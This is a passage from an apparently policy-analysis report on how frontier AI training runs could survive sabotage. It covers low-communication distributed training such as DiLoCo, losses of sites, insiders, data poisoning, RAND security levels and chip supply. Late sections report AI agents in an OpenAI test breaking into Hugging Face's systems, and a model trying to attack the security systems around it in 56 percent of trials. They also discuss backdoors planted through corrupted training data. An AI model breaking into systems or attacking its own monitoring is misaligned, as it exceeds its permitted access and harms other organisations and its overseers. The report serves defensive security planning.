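Wildeford and Delaney suggested that distributed computing could make an AI project less dependent on any one building. Spreading the training would also reduce the need to keep a spare cluster idle, because a company that already trains on a dozen sites can continue on the ones that survive. Until a few years ago, training this way was hardly practical because distant sites couldn't exchange data fast enough.

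### Why training favored one site

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge amount of text, which it works through in batches. After each batch, the training software calculates how to adjust each parameter (one of the numbers that make up the model's weights) to improve the predictions slightly. Engineers call this set of adjustments the gradient.

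One chip would take far too long to process a batch, so engineers put copies of the model on many groups of chips and split the batch among them. Each group calculates a gradient from its own share. The groups average their gradients and apply the same adjustment to their copies, which keeps the copies identical. This completes one step, and no group can start the next until the slowest has finished.

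If a model has a trillion parameters and each adjustment takes 16 bits, every copy produces 16 terabits (trillion bits) of adjustments per step. In the usual way of combining them, each site sends nearly twice that amount, once to add its numbers to the total and once to pass the total on. If a step takes ten seconds, each site has to send about 3.2 terabits a second for the whole run. A business internet connection of 10 gigabits a second would be about 320 times too slow.

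If the sites synchronize only once every 100 steps, they send the same 32 terabits every 1,000 seconds, or about 32 gigabits a second on average. But they need to send it all at once, which takes 320 seconds on a 100-gigabit link. If the chips waited for the exchange to finish, they would be idle about a quarter of the time, so engineers try to send the data while the chips keep computing. Distance matters less, since a signal crosses 1,000 kilometers of fiber in about 5 milliseconds.

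### How DiLoCo works

Low-communication training lets distant groups of chips exchange updates rarely instead of at every step. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced at Google DeepMind. It repeats four stages:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training data.
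2. Each site trains its copy separately for a set number of local steps, usually 500 in the original work.
3. Each site calculates how far its parameters have moved from the starting copy. The sites then average these changes.
4. An outer update applies the averaged change to the starting copy. Every site receives the result and begins again from it.

Suppose one parameter starts at 5.0, and three sites change it to 4.4, 4.6 and 4.8. Simple averaging would reduce the parameter by 0.4, to 4.6. DiLoCo's outer update also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds, which worked better than simple averaging in the experiments.

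In their main experiment, Douillard and colleagues trained a model with 150 million parameters on eight groups of chips and measured its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. DiLoCo reached 15.02, slightly better than the 15.30 of a conventional run with the same computing and training time, and it communicated 500 times less. A third run used the same computing as DiLoCo for eight times as many updates, one after another. It reached 14.72, so it used the computing more efficiently, but it took eight times as long. The largest model they tested had only 400 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of the leading models at the time.

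Two of their smaller experiments are relevant to sabotage. In one, they changed the number of groups during training. Runs that started with eight groups and dropped to four ended about as well as runs that did the reverse, so the total amount of computing mattered much more than its timing. In the other, each group had a 50 percent chance of failing to send its update in any round, which made perplexity only 2.1 percent worse.

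### Later evidence on quality and lost sites

It was unclear whether DiLoCo would still work well in larger models. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) compared it with conventional training in models from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, with DiLoCo's copies of the model synchronizing every 30 steps. With eight copies, DiLoCo's loss, another measure of prediction error, was 3.9 percent higher than conventional training's at the smallest size and 1.1 percent higher at the largest. With two copies, DiLoCo had slightly lower loss at 2.4 billion parameters and also in test runs at 4 billion and 10 billion.

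A penalty of 1.1 percent matters because even a small reduction in loss takes a lot of compute. In the conventional runs, going from 1.3 billion to 2.4 billion parameters took about 3.4 times the compute and lowered the loss by 5.4 percent. At that rate, making up 1.1 percent would take about a quarter more compute. The penalty may be much smaller in a frontier model, because it shrank steadily as model size increased, but nobody has published a test at that scale.

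Another weakness of the original DiLoCo was that all the sites waited for the slowest one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removed this requirement. Each group of chips keeps training without waiting for the others and sends pieces of its model to a central synchronizer. The synchronizer combines whatever arrives within a short window, gives more weight to groups that have processed more data, and sends back the result. If a group disappears, the synchronizer leaves it out. When the group returns, it copies the current model from another group and rejoins.

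The researchers tested the system by simulating breakdowns. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds. With the chips split into eight groups, the new system used 88 percent of its capacity for useful work. A conventional system used 58 percent if it could drop failed chips and continue, and 27 percent if it couldn't. Models trained under these conditions did about as well on standard tests with the new system as with the conventional one that could drop chips. The real experiments used only on the order of a thousand chips.

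*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google also used the system to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. In other tests, researchers deliberately made whole groups of chips fail, and training continued on the remaining chips. These are the published experiments that come closest to testing the loss of a site.

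### The largest completed runs

The largest published run using a method based on DiLoCo appears to be the one that produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (*Covenant-72B*, 2026) trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using chips that belonged to contributors in many places. Contributors were expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, and they could join or leave at any time. In each round, up to 20 contributors trained for 20 minutes, compressed their changes to the model more than 146-fold, and exchanged them over ordinary internet connections in about 70 seconds. The chips were therefore computing about 94.5 percent of the time.

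At least 70 contributors took part in the run, about 17 per round on average. The finished model did about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional data center on nearly twice as much text. That is a good result for scattered contributors, but Llama 2 dates from 2023.

*Agora* (July 2026) describes a run with more contributors and a smaller model. Over 40 days, 330 contributors trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens, mostly with consumer graphics cards. The run was 63 percent as efficient as a conventional one. Each contributor held only one part of the model, so a thief couldn't get the whole model from any one of them. But each part needs several holders, because training would stop if a part lost all of its holders.

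These runs are much smaller than frontier training runs. Covenant-72B used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, according to Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). Epoch AI's figures imply about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, roughly a thousand times as much. Twenty contributors with eight chips each have 160 chips, while Colossus 2 has 550,000, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*. Companies may have used low-communication training on a larger scale without publishing it.

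### Epoch AI's design for a 10-gigawatt run

A company with enough money can also solve the communication problem by building a faster network. Epoch AI designed a 10-gigawatt training run that synchronizes at every step over private fiber. Epoch's summary describes a dozen sites, but its detailed example has 23, all near gas power plants with spare capacity in the eastern United States. Epoch spread the run out because few places could supply 10 gigawatts of electricity, not to protect it against attack.

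| Part of the design | Assumption or result |
|---|---|
| Sites | 23, with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts each |
| Chips | About 3.7 million |
| Model | 72 trillion parameters, with 4 trillion active for each token |
| Training | 5 × 10²⁸ operations in about 100 days |
| Steps | 1.8 million, at about 4.8 seconds each |
| Network | A 4,800-kilometer ring carrying 6 petabits a second between neighbors |
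| Time to synchronize | About 0.22 seconds |
| Cost of the network | About $410 million |

The model's gradient is about 1.15 petabits (1,150 terabits), which takes 0.19 seconds to send at 6 petabits a second, and the signal takes another 0.024 seconds to travel around the ring. Even if the chips sat idle during every exchange, the run would last at most five days longer than on a single site. The network would cost less than 1 percent of the estimated $90 billion needed to build the data centers, and the servers would cost another $150 billion.

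Some of the assumptions are generous. Epoch AI doubts that these particular power plants could lend so much capacity. It also assumes that coordination inside each site, which is already difficult, is a solved problem. The builder would need permission to lay fiber across many states, and the five-day figure does not account for breakdowns. On the other hand, the example is all pretraining, the hardest kind of work to spread out, and it uses chips that were already available in 2025.

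Epoch AI concludes that spreading a training run over many sites is feasible but that companies will build multi-gigawatt sites first. Long links between sites add points of failure and complicate the software, and each site needs its own permits and local workforce. A single large site can also run any future training method, including one that needs more communication. Epoch AI expects companies to spread a cluster out only when they can't get enough power in one place. That would probably happen at scales above 10 gigawatts, with individual sites of hundreds of megawatts to a few gigawatts.

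If that is right, companies left to themselves will concentrate their compute as long as the power supply allows. A government that wanted dispersal for security would have to ask for it before then and probably help pay for it. The network is fairly cheap, so most of the extra cost would come from delay, duplicated construction and more complicated engineering.

### What companies do across linked campuses

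Companies already train across several buildings, and sometimes across several campuses. Google split its Gemini 2.5 run among nearby buildings, and Epoch AI estimates that there were probably two to four. *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, by Kryś, Sharma and Egan, lists OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as models trained across more than one data center. It also describes a Google region in Iowa and Nebraska with data centers about 100 kilometers apart. It tentatively suggests that companies spread training across sites to get around limits on power.

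Nvidia has tested training a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Microsoft plans a network of large AI data centers in different regions that could work together on one training run. The network would include its Wisconsin site, which should eventually use several gigawatts.

| Run, test or design | Parameters | Where the chips are |
|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B, the *Agora* model | 8.6 billion | 330 contributors over 40 days |
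| Google DeepMind test | 12 billion | Four regions of the United States |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Up to 20 contributors in each round |
| Nvidia test | 340 billion | Two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart |
| Epoch AI design (not built) | 72 trillion | 23 sites in the eastern United States |

A linked campus gives limited protection because its buildings may share a substation. Data centers 100 kilometers apart usually have different substations, but they may use the same regional grid. An attacker who can reach one can usually reach the other, as Ukraine did with Yandex's sites.

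Splitting a run between two large sites also gives only limited protection. If a company divides the work equally and loses one site, the remaining work takes twice as long. That is better than stopping, but the company may still lose its lead in a close race.

### Reinforcement learning and inference

After pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, developers use reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, software scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Producing the attempts takes a great deal of compute, but a site needs only a recent copy of the model to do it. The site sends back text and scores, which are far smaller than a gradient. A trillion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter takes up 16 terabits, so a site with a 100-gigabit-per-second link could download a new copy in under three minutes.

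Epoch AI expects much of the compute in a 10-gigawatt cluster to go into reinforcement learning and producing synthetic training data, both of which are easier to spread across sites than pretraining. A decentralized project called INTELLECT-2 has already used reinforcement learning to improve an existing model. But the chips that turn scored attempts into new weights still need a fast network. If a company lost the site that housed them, learning would stop until another site took over, even if every other site was undamaged.

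Inference, which means running a finished model, is even easier to spread over many sites. Each site has its own copy and answers requests independently, so losing a quarter of the sites reduces capacity by a quarter. In the "intelligence recursion" that worries Hendrycks and Khoja, many copies of an AI system would do research, and much of that work would be inference. The copies would still need large clusters for their biggest experiments. But if rivals waited until the recursion began before attacking, the work might no longer depend on one or two buildings.

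### What losing three of twelve sites would cost

Suppose a country spreads a 100-day pretraining run over twelve equal sites, each with a full copy of the model, and an attack closes three of them. The other nine still have the model, so the run loses very little progress, but they have only 75 percent of the original compute. If nobody repairs the closed sites, the remaining work takes a third longer. If the attack comes on the first day, the run takes 133 days. If it comes on day 60, the last 40 days of work take about 53, and the run takes 113 days.

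| Sites lost on the first day | Compute left | Length of the run | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 109 days | 9 days |
| 3 | 75% | 133 days | 33 days |
| 5 | 58% | 171 days | 71 days |
| 8 | 33% | 300 days | 200 days |

To erase a two-month lead, an attacker has to close five of the twelve sites at the start and keep them closed, or eight to erase a six-month lead. If the run used a single site, one successful attack could be enough, since repairs at the AWS sites in the Gulf were still unfinished after almost eight months.

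This protection is worth some loss of speed. Suppose dispersal lengthens the run from 100 to 110 days, and an attacker could close a single site for eight months or three of twelve dispersed sites permanently. Losing three sites at the start would add about 37 days to the dispersed run, while losing the single site would add 240. On average, dispersal saves time if the chance of an attack is above about 5 percent. But the ten-day delay is certain, and a government that thinks an attack is unlikely may not accept it.

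Dispersal also makes air defense harder. A government with 120 interceptors can put them all around one site, but only ten at each of twelve. An attacker that concentrates on three sites will probably get through, but will cause only the 33-day delay. To stop the project, it has to attack many more sites, which takes more weapons and makes the campaign harder to deny. One transformer fire might be an accident, but nobody would believe that about fires at eight AI sites in a month. Dispersal is therefore especially useful against the covert sabotage that proponents of MAIM expect first.

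### When the sites fail together

The twelve-site calculation assumes that losing three sites leaves the other nine working, which won't be true if the sites depend on the same things, most obviously the same electricity grid. If four separate grids each supply three sites, the failure of one grid removes a quarter of the compute, or half if there are only two grids with six sites each. The blackout of April 2025 cut power across almost all of mainland Spain. Most customers had electricity again by the next day, but an outage caused by damage to large transformers could last much longer. Sites that generate their own power from gas may also share pipelines.

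The sites also need to communicate. A ring of fiber like the one in Epoch AI's design stays connected after one break, but two breaks in different places divide it. Its builders would have no good substitute, because the design's 6 petabits a second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Low-communication training would reduce the traffic. If the same sites synchronized every 100 steps, each link would carry an average of about 2.4 terabits a second in each direction, even without compression. Existing cables can carry that much, so the company could rent backup capacity on other routes.

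With low-communication training, a site that lost its connection could also keep working alone for a while. In the 2023 experiments, DiLoCo still worked well when half the updates were lost, but the losses were random and each affected only a single round. If a site were cut off for weeks, its copy of the model would drift further from the others, and its work might be of little use when the site reconnected.

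Software is harder to separate because all twelve sites need compatible versions of the training program, so one faulty update could stop them all within minutes. The company can reduce this risk by trying each change at one site first. A central synchronizer creates a similar dependence. Douillard, Rush and colleagues run theirs on ordinary processors, which they consider very stable, but a company that expected sabotage would also want a replacement ready elsewhere.

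Even when a training run is spread over a dozen sites, each with its own technicians, the few engineers who understand the whole run may work in one office. If they can't work, perhaps because of an attack on the office or a shutdown of its systems, the sites may run only until the first serious problem. Training a second team elsewhere would help, but it would add to the people and connections to secure, which already increase with the number of sites.

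The published tests don't cover these shared failures. In the simulation by Douillard, Rush and colleagues, chips failed at random, which is a reasonable model of ordinary breakdowns but not of sabotage, because an attacker chooses what to damage and when. The 88 percent figure therefore shows that the method copes with frequent small failures, but not how a run would fare if it lost a third of its sites on the same day.

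### More targets or hidden ones

So far, dispersal has meant giving a rival more sites to attack, all in locations it knows. The UAE's plan to spread its largest campus over the country would work this way. Dispersal could also mean using sites too small for a rival to find, which would be much better protection if it worked.

Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, acknowledges that spreading a training run over many sites doesn't work for sites of the size companies want. If a 1-gigawatt cluster were split into twelve equal parts, each would still draw about 83 megawatts, more than Yandex's site in Kaluga. The smallest site in Epoch AI's design would draw about 300 megawatts.

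Rahman then considers sites small enough to escape notice, each with no more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The paper is about developers evading an international limit on AI training, but its results also apply to a state hiding from saboteurs. Rahman built a computer model of training runs across such sites from published experiments, including Covenant-72B, and estimates that hidden sites with $31 million of hardware could match a conventional run of 10²⁵ operations. Matching a run ten times as large, at 10²⁶ operations, would take thousands of sites and $3.8 billion of hardware, more than 120 times as much money.

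The main reason is that combining the work of separate copies becomes less efficient as their number grows. Small sites also can't hold very large models, so the developer has to train a smaller model on far more data than is ideal. After adjusting for this, Rahman finds that the $3.8 billion run would produce a model about as good as a well-planned conventional run of 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about three times as many operations.

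These figures suggest that hidden training could probably produce a strong model but not a leading one, whereas Rahman concludes that it could match current frontier models. Even the weaker claim is uncertain, because the computer model extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 copies to as many as 250 times that number. Rahman thinks most of these extrapolations are pessimistic, so better methods could make hidden training more effective than the figures suggest.

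A state in a race also has less time to train. Rahman allows up to two years for a hidden run, assuming that a treaty has slowed everyone else down. Without a treaty, chips and software improve and budgets grow so fast that a run longer than about four and a half months is overtaken by one that starts later with better equipment. To finish in that time, a developer who had planned on two years would need more than five times as much hardware, and spreading it over more sites would reduce efficiency further.

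A project with thousands of sites would also be hard to keep secret because its owner would have to buy a large number of chips, and many people would know about at least part of the work. Rahman expects chip tracking, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective ways to find such a project. A rival state would have fewer rights to inspect than a treaty organization, but it would have spies. Epoch AI sees little advantage in very small data centers except perhaps concealment.

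A state could still hide some of the less demanding work. Rahman notes that improving an existing model is easier to distribute than pretraining, and each site that runs a finished model can work independently. Small hidden sites could therefore preserve and use a model after an attack on the large ones, but they would be much less useful for training its successor.

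## Protection against hacking, insiders and corrupted training

A training run spread over a dozen sites still relies on the same software, training data and people who maintain them. A rival can interfere with any of these without getting past air defenses or a concrete roof. It may also escape blame, because large training runs often break down and engineers would have little reason at first to treat another failure as an attack.

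### Building controls, software and staff

Computers run the pumps, fans and electrical equipment in a data center. Operators of large sites also use management software to track the power and space available in each rack (Lee, 2025, *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence*). If an intruder disrupted the building controls, the site could lose cooling or electricity, and the chips would slow down or switch off. Operators would usually notice this within minutes, but false readings would be harder to spot, so it helps to have some instruments that work independently of the control system. A saved copy of the model protects nearly all the training work, but damaged equipment would still need to be replaced.

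Tampering with software or data harms the model itself. A crude change makes training fail visibly, because the model's prediction error jumps. A subtle one might make the model slightly worse or give it a backdoor, which is harmful behavior that appears only in particular circumstances. According to NDTV, Anthropic expects backdoors from deliberately corrupted data to be "especially difficult to catch."

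Even a small loss of quality could be useful to a rival. Experiments by Charles and colleagues suggest that making up a 1.1 percent increase in prediction error takes a quarter more compute. A 100-day run would then need another 25 days on the same hardware, and the engineers might blame their own design rather than sabotage.

Engineers can look for tampering by repeating a sample of the calculations on separate machines and comparing the results. They can also check that data files haven't changed since someone approved them. Neither check detects data that was already corrupt when it arrived.

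An insider, meaning an employee or contractor with legitimate access, could disrupt the facility or the training, and may know which checks colleagues rely on. Access records can reveal unusual activity, and requiring two people to approve important changes makes it harder for an insider to act alone. Backups limit the damage only if the insider can't alter or delete them, so the company should keep some at another site under different staff.

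### What saved copies can recover

Suppose a company saves its model every hour during a 100-day run. A power cut then destroys at most an hour of training, but if someone has tampered with the software, engineers have to go back to the last copy made before the tampering. The table assumes that the tampering began on day 40 and that the run stops for a seven-day investigation once it is discovered.

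| Tampering discovered | Training to repeat | Total delay |
|---|---|---|
| Day 41 | 1 day | 8 days |
| Day 60 | 20 days | 27 days |
| Day 100 | 60 days | 67 days |

Early detection therefore matters more than frequent saving. The company also needs to keep old copies. If it had kept only those from the last two weeks, a discovery on day 60 would force it to restart training from scratch, and the delay would be 67 days instead of 27. If a full copy takes 15 terabytes, keeping one for each of the 100 days takes 1.5 petabytes, which is little storage for a large AI site.

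If corrupt data was present from the first day of training, the company has no clean copy of the model to return to. It would have to repair the finished model with further training, if it could, or start over without the bad data.

### RAND's five security levels

The most widely used scale for AI security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). It has five levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop, and each level includes the measures from the levels below it. The researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies.

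| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access records |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Guarded data centers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal groups, terrorists and insiders | Approval by several people, two independent layers of defense |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading states | Isolated storage for weights, hardware limits on outgoing data, four layers |
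| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

If eight layers of security each had an even chance of stopping an attack, and the layers were independent, only 1 attack in 256 would get through. An insider who already has permission to pass several of the layers would be much more likely to succeed.

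RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security agencies. The experts mostly agreed about the lower levels but not about the top two. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best-resourced states.

The scale measures protection against theft. RAND excluded the corruption of training data, and also left aside the integrity of the model (whether anyone has altered it) and its availability (whether its owner can use it). Many of the measures would still obstruct a saboteur, but a few would make sabotage worse:

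| Measure | Effect on theft | Effect on sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated network | Blocks remote theft | Blocks remote attacks, but not insiders or tampered equipment |
| Approval by two people | Hinders a lone thief | Hinders a lone saboteur |
| Running only approved code | Closes off many routes | Stops unapproved changes |
| Limits on outgoing data | Make copying the weights very slow | Almost none; may slow backups |
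| Few copies of the model | Leaves less to guard | Makes a total loss more likely |
| No spare way to recover encryption keys | Closes a back door | Makes losing the keys permanent |

RAND's SL5 measures include the last of these. They also put security ahead of keeping the system running, and even forbid engineers to connect an outside device to the isolated network to fix an urgent fault. That is sensible if the main fear is theft, but it could turn a short interruption into a long one. A company worried about both theft and long interruptions needs several copies of its model, each guarded as strictly as the original.

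### Work toward SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group founded in March 2025, has gone further toward covering sabotage. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is meant to protect the integrity and availability of AI systems as well as their secrecy. It is designed for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion. This first draft covers only measures that companies have to start years in advance.

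Under the draft, the whole development network has no connection to outside networks. Systems that handle model weights sit in a smaller enclosure within it, where only tested and approved code can run. Staff with the highest clearance must be present in pairs, and they escort everyone else. Incoming data stays in a separate area until software has screened it, and people review anything suspicious.

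Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the screening can't yet stop a sophisticated attacker, because nobody has found a reliable way to detect corrupted data. They also doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough without government help. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) also argues for government involvement, because each extra layer of security costs a company more while much of the benefit goes to the rest of the country.

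Running a finished model securely is easier than securing training, because during training engineers keep changing the code and bringing in new data. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a design for SL5 sites that would serve trained models. The design uses equipment that lets data travel in only one direction, and builders could construct such sites today with proven technology.

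Official standards are at an earlier stage. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* found that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has since published a draft analysis with basic recommendations, according to the law-firm alert *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). The agenda for a July workshop at NIST (2026) included talks on the SL5 draft and on a RAND standard for SL3.

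### The level companies have reached

Public statements about current security are vague. Google DeepMind has claimed SL2, while OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes the safeguards around its most capable model, gives no RAND level. No leading developer appears to have claimed SL4 or SL5. An outside estimate, in the newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap*, put the leading companies broadly at SL3 in 2026.

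AI companies also differ in their plans to protect against states. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an earlier survey of company policies, found that only Anthropic said it wanted to do this, and that it did not seem on track to do so in time. DeepMind's plans stopped at SL4. Anthropic now lists preventing sabotage, as well as theft, among its security goals. But its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says it expected some countermeasures against states to be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve alone.

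Anthropic's record shows how much security depends on outsiders. In April 2026, unauthorized users reportedly reached its Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an incident that Anthropic contained within 90 minutes of learning about it, with no weights taken. The fast response is reassuring, but the 90 minutes don't include the time before Anthropic knew about the incident.

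Barnett and Scher say that peace through mutual sabotage requires security strong enough to stop terrorists but too weak to stop states. If the leading companies are at SL3, they are close to meeting this condition, and a capable state could probably sabotage a frontier project covertly if it made this a priority. This estimate is rough because a company could be good at preventing theft but poor at noticing corrupted data, or the reverse.

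### Stuxnet and the limits of isolation

Stuxnet is the best-known case of covert sabotage against computers isolated from the internet. This malicious software, which most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2009 and 2010. It probably reached the plant's control computers on portable drives or contractors' equipment. It made centrifuges run at harmful speeds while operators saw normal readings. RAND lists Iran's nuclear program among organizations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

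Isolation still made the attack much harder. The attackers could not count on controlling the software remotely, so they had to decide in advance what it would do, which took detailed knowledge of the plant and long preparation. Isolation did not stop people from carrying infected equipment inside, and it did not correct the false readings.

Estimates of how much Stuxnet delayed Iran's uranium enrichment differ widely. In December 2010, the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Stuxnet might have destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at the Natanz plant. David Sanger reported in The New York Times in 2012 that Obama administration officials put the setback at 18 months to two years, though other experts were skeptical. Ivanka Barzashka argued in the RUSI Journal in 2013 that the evidence of a serious delay was inconclusive, since Iran's enrichment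 capacity had kept growing. The dispute may never be resolved, because nobody can observe how fast that capacity would have grown without Stuxnet.

A similar attack would delay an AI project by 18 to 24 months, or three to four times a six-month lead, if the officials' estimate is right, but perhaps by very little if Barzashka is right. An AI company can restore a clean copy of its model much faster than Iran could build centrifuges. But an AI project takes in new code and data every day, while a plant's control software seldom changes, so there are many more chances for something harmful to get in.

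### AI in attack and defense

Until recently, an operation like Stuxnet required rare human experts. AI can now do some of their work. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Mythos Preview had taken over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. The takeover requires 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Across all 10 attempts, the model completed an average of 22 steps.

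The test network was easier to attack than a real target because it had no staff defending it, it lacked security tools that companies commonly use, and setting off alarms did not count against the model. The result therefore doesn't show that AI could get into a well-guarded site unnoticed, but it does suggest that weakly defended contractors and suppliers are at greater risk. Suppliers were already targets. Lee describes a 2024 ransomware attack on Bender, a German company that supplies power equipment to data centers.

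OpenAI's Astra model appears to be stronger still. OpenAI says that in expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and combined them to run commands on the underlying computer. These are the company's own results, from a version with fewer restrictions than the one most customers get. Nevo warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that such models will increasingly help attackers with few resources. More states may then be capable of covert sabotage, which would make it harder to tell which one is responsible.

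Defenders can use the same models. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it expects AI to do most security work soon and is investing in automated tests of its own defenses. A leading developer has its newest model before anyone else, so it can search its systems for flaws first. This helps only if it can fix what it finds. A software update may take only hours to install, but a flaw built into a chip can last as long as the chip.

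A developer's own AI systems can also act like insiders. In July 2026, AI agents taking part in an OpenAI security test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI later tested whether models would attack the security systems around them instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 percent of trials, while a later model, Astra, never did. Thiergart and colleagues count misbehaving AI as an insider threat, but their first draft contains no measures specifically against it.

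### The cost in speed and the conflict with dispersal

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident provides a rare measure of how much tighter security slows AI development. The company paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28. It also estimated that monitoring its models takes about 20 percent as much compute as the work being monitored. With a fixed supply of compute, 100 days of such work would therefore take 120. OpenAI made these changes mainly to contain its own models and prevent misuse, but isolation and monitoring would also help against a foreign saboteur.

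Responding to alarms takes time as well. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* points out that ordinary monitoring tools may not keep up with the data in an AI cluster, and that stopping to investigate wastes expensive computing time. If a false alarm stopped a run for one day after every nine days of training, the run would lose a tenth of its time even without an attack. Managers in a race would be tempted to ignore some alarms.

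The SL5 Task Force wants companies that have made the long-term preparations to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. The change could take up all of a six-month lead. A company that waited until a rival seemed likely to attack might still be making the change when the attack came, so companies would have to accept some of the burden earlier.

Strict security also conflicts with dispersal. The draft standard keeps each enclosure for the weights in a single building and limits how much data can leave it, so larger transfers must go on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues say this could make training across distant sites infeasible, though they suggest some reinforcement learning might work if the sites exchanged updates once a day.

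A daily exchange would be very infrequent even for low-communication training. If each training step takes ten seconds, a site completes 8,640 steps a day, about 17 times the 500 steps between exchanges in the original DiLoCo experiments. Nobody has shown that a frontier model would train well this way. The paper leaves open whether strong enough encryption could make long-distance links safe.

More sites also mean more people to trust. Suppose that one trusted employee in a thousand secretly works for a rival, independently of the others. The chance that a project with *n* such employees has at least one saboteur is:

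1 − 0.999^*n*

If each trusted employee independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a saboteur, the chance of having at least one is about 18 percent for a single site with 200 trusted employees and about 45 percent for twelve sites with 50 each. A saboteur who works on the cooling system at one of the twelve sites can damage only a small part of the project, but one who can change the shared software may be able to damage all of it. Dispersal therefore limits the damage a technician can do much more than the damage a programmer can do.

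A centralized project needs fewer guards, clearances and outside connections. It also gives a rival's spies a single place to study and makes each insider there far more useful to them. Ideas are harder to keep secret than model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that someone can give away a useful technique in a brief conversation. Limiting who knows how the training works would make sabotage harder, but fewer colleagues would be able to tell when something is wrong.

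A compromise is to train at one or two tightly guarded sites and send copies of the model by courier to another site, which does other work until the project needs it. This backup site needs no permanent link to the others. If the copies travel once a day, an attack that destroyed the training sites would set the project back about a day of training, plus the time to restart. Training would then run more slowly because the backup site is smaller.

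### Repeating covert sabotage

A covert attack can continue for a long time before anyone notices it. The makers of Stuxnet released several versions before it was discovered in 2010. Once the victim discovers the attack, it can remove the software, close the route the attacker used and look for similar weaknesses. The attacker then needs another way in, and every further failure at the site will arouse more suspicion.

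Suppose the first attack delays a project by 60 days, and the defender learns enough each time to reduce the next delay to a fraction *r* of the last. However many attacks follow, the total delay can't exceed:

60 / (1 − *r*) days

If each attack does half as much harm as the one before, the total delay stays below 120 days, and a six-month lead survives. To erase that lead, each attack would have to do at least two-thirds as much harm as the last, and even then the attacker would need a very long series. A state with several unrelated ways in might do better for a while, especially if it used them all before the defender discovered any.

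AI could raise or lower *r*, since it helps attackers find new flaws and helps defenders close them. Insiders are harder to eliminate, because a company can't replace its whole staff during a training run. A second or third covert attack is therefore plausible, but an attacker could not count on delaying an alert defender indefinitely.

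## Chip supply and rebuilding after an attack

A saved copy of a model is useful only if its owner still has enough chips to continue the work. After a large attack, a state can replace the chips it lost or reassign surviving chips from less important uses. Better algorithms also help by reducing the number of chips needed for a given result. An attack sets the state back by months or years, depending on how quickly it can restore its computing capacity.

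Researchers define effective compute as physical compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. If someone finds a way to train an equally good model with half the calculations, the same chips provide twice the effective compute. That method would survive an attack that destroyed the chips.

### Where AI chips come from

An AI chip combines logic dies, which do the calculations, with stacks of fast memory called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Fabrication plants, or fabs, make both from silicon wafers, using lithography machines that print the circuits with light. Advanced packaging then joins the logic and memory. A few companies dominate each stage. The facts in the first three rows of the table come from *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank.

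| Stage | Main companies | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic chips | TSMC of Taiwan | About 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips |
| Memory | Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron | Three main producers, down from over 20 significant ones in the 1990s |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Its CoWoS method is used in nearly every major AI chip |
| Most advanced lithography machines | ASML of the Netherlands | The only company that sells them |

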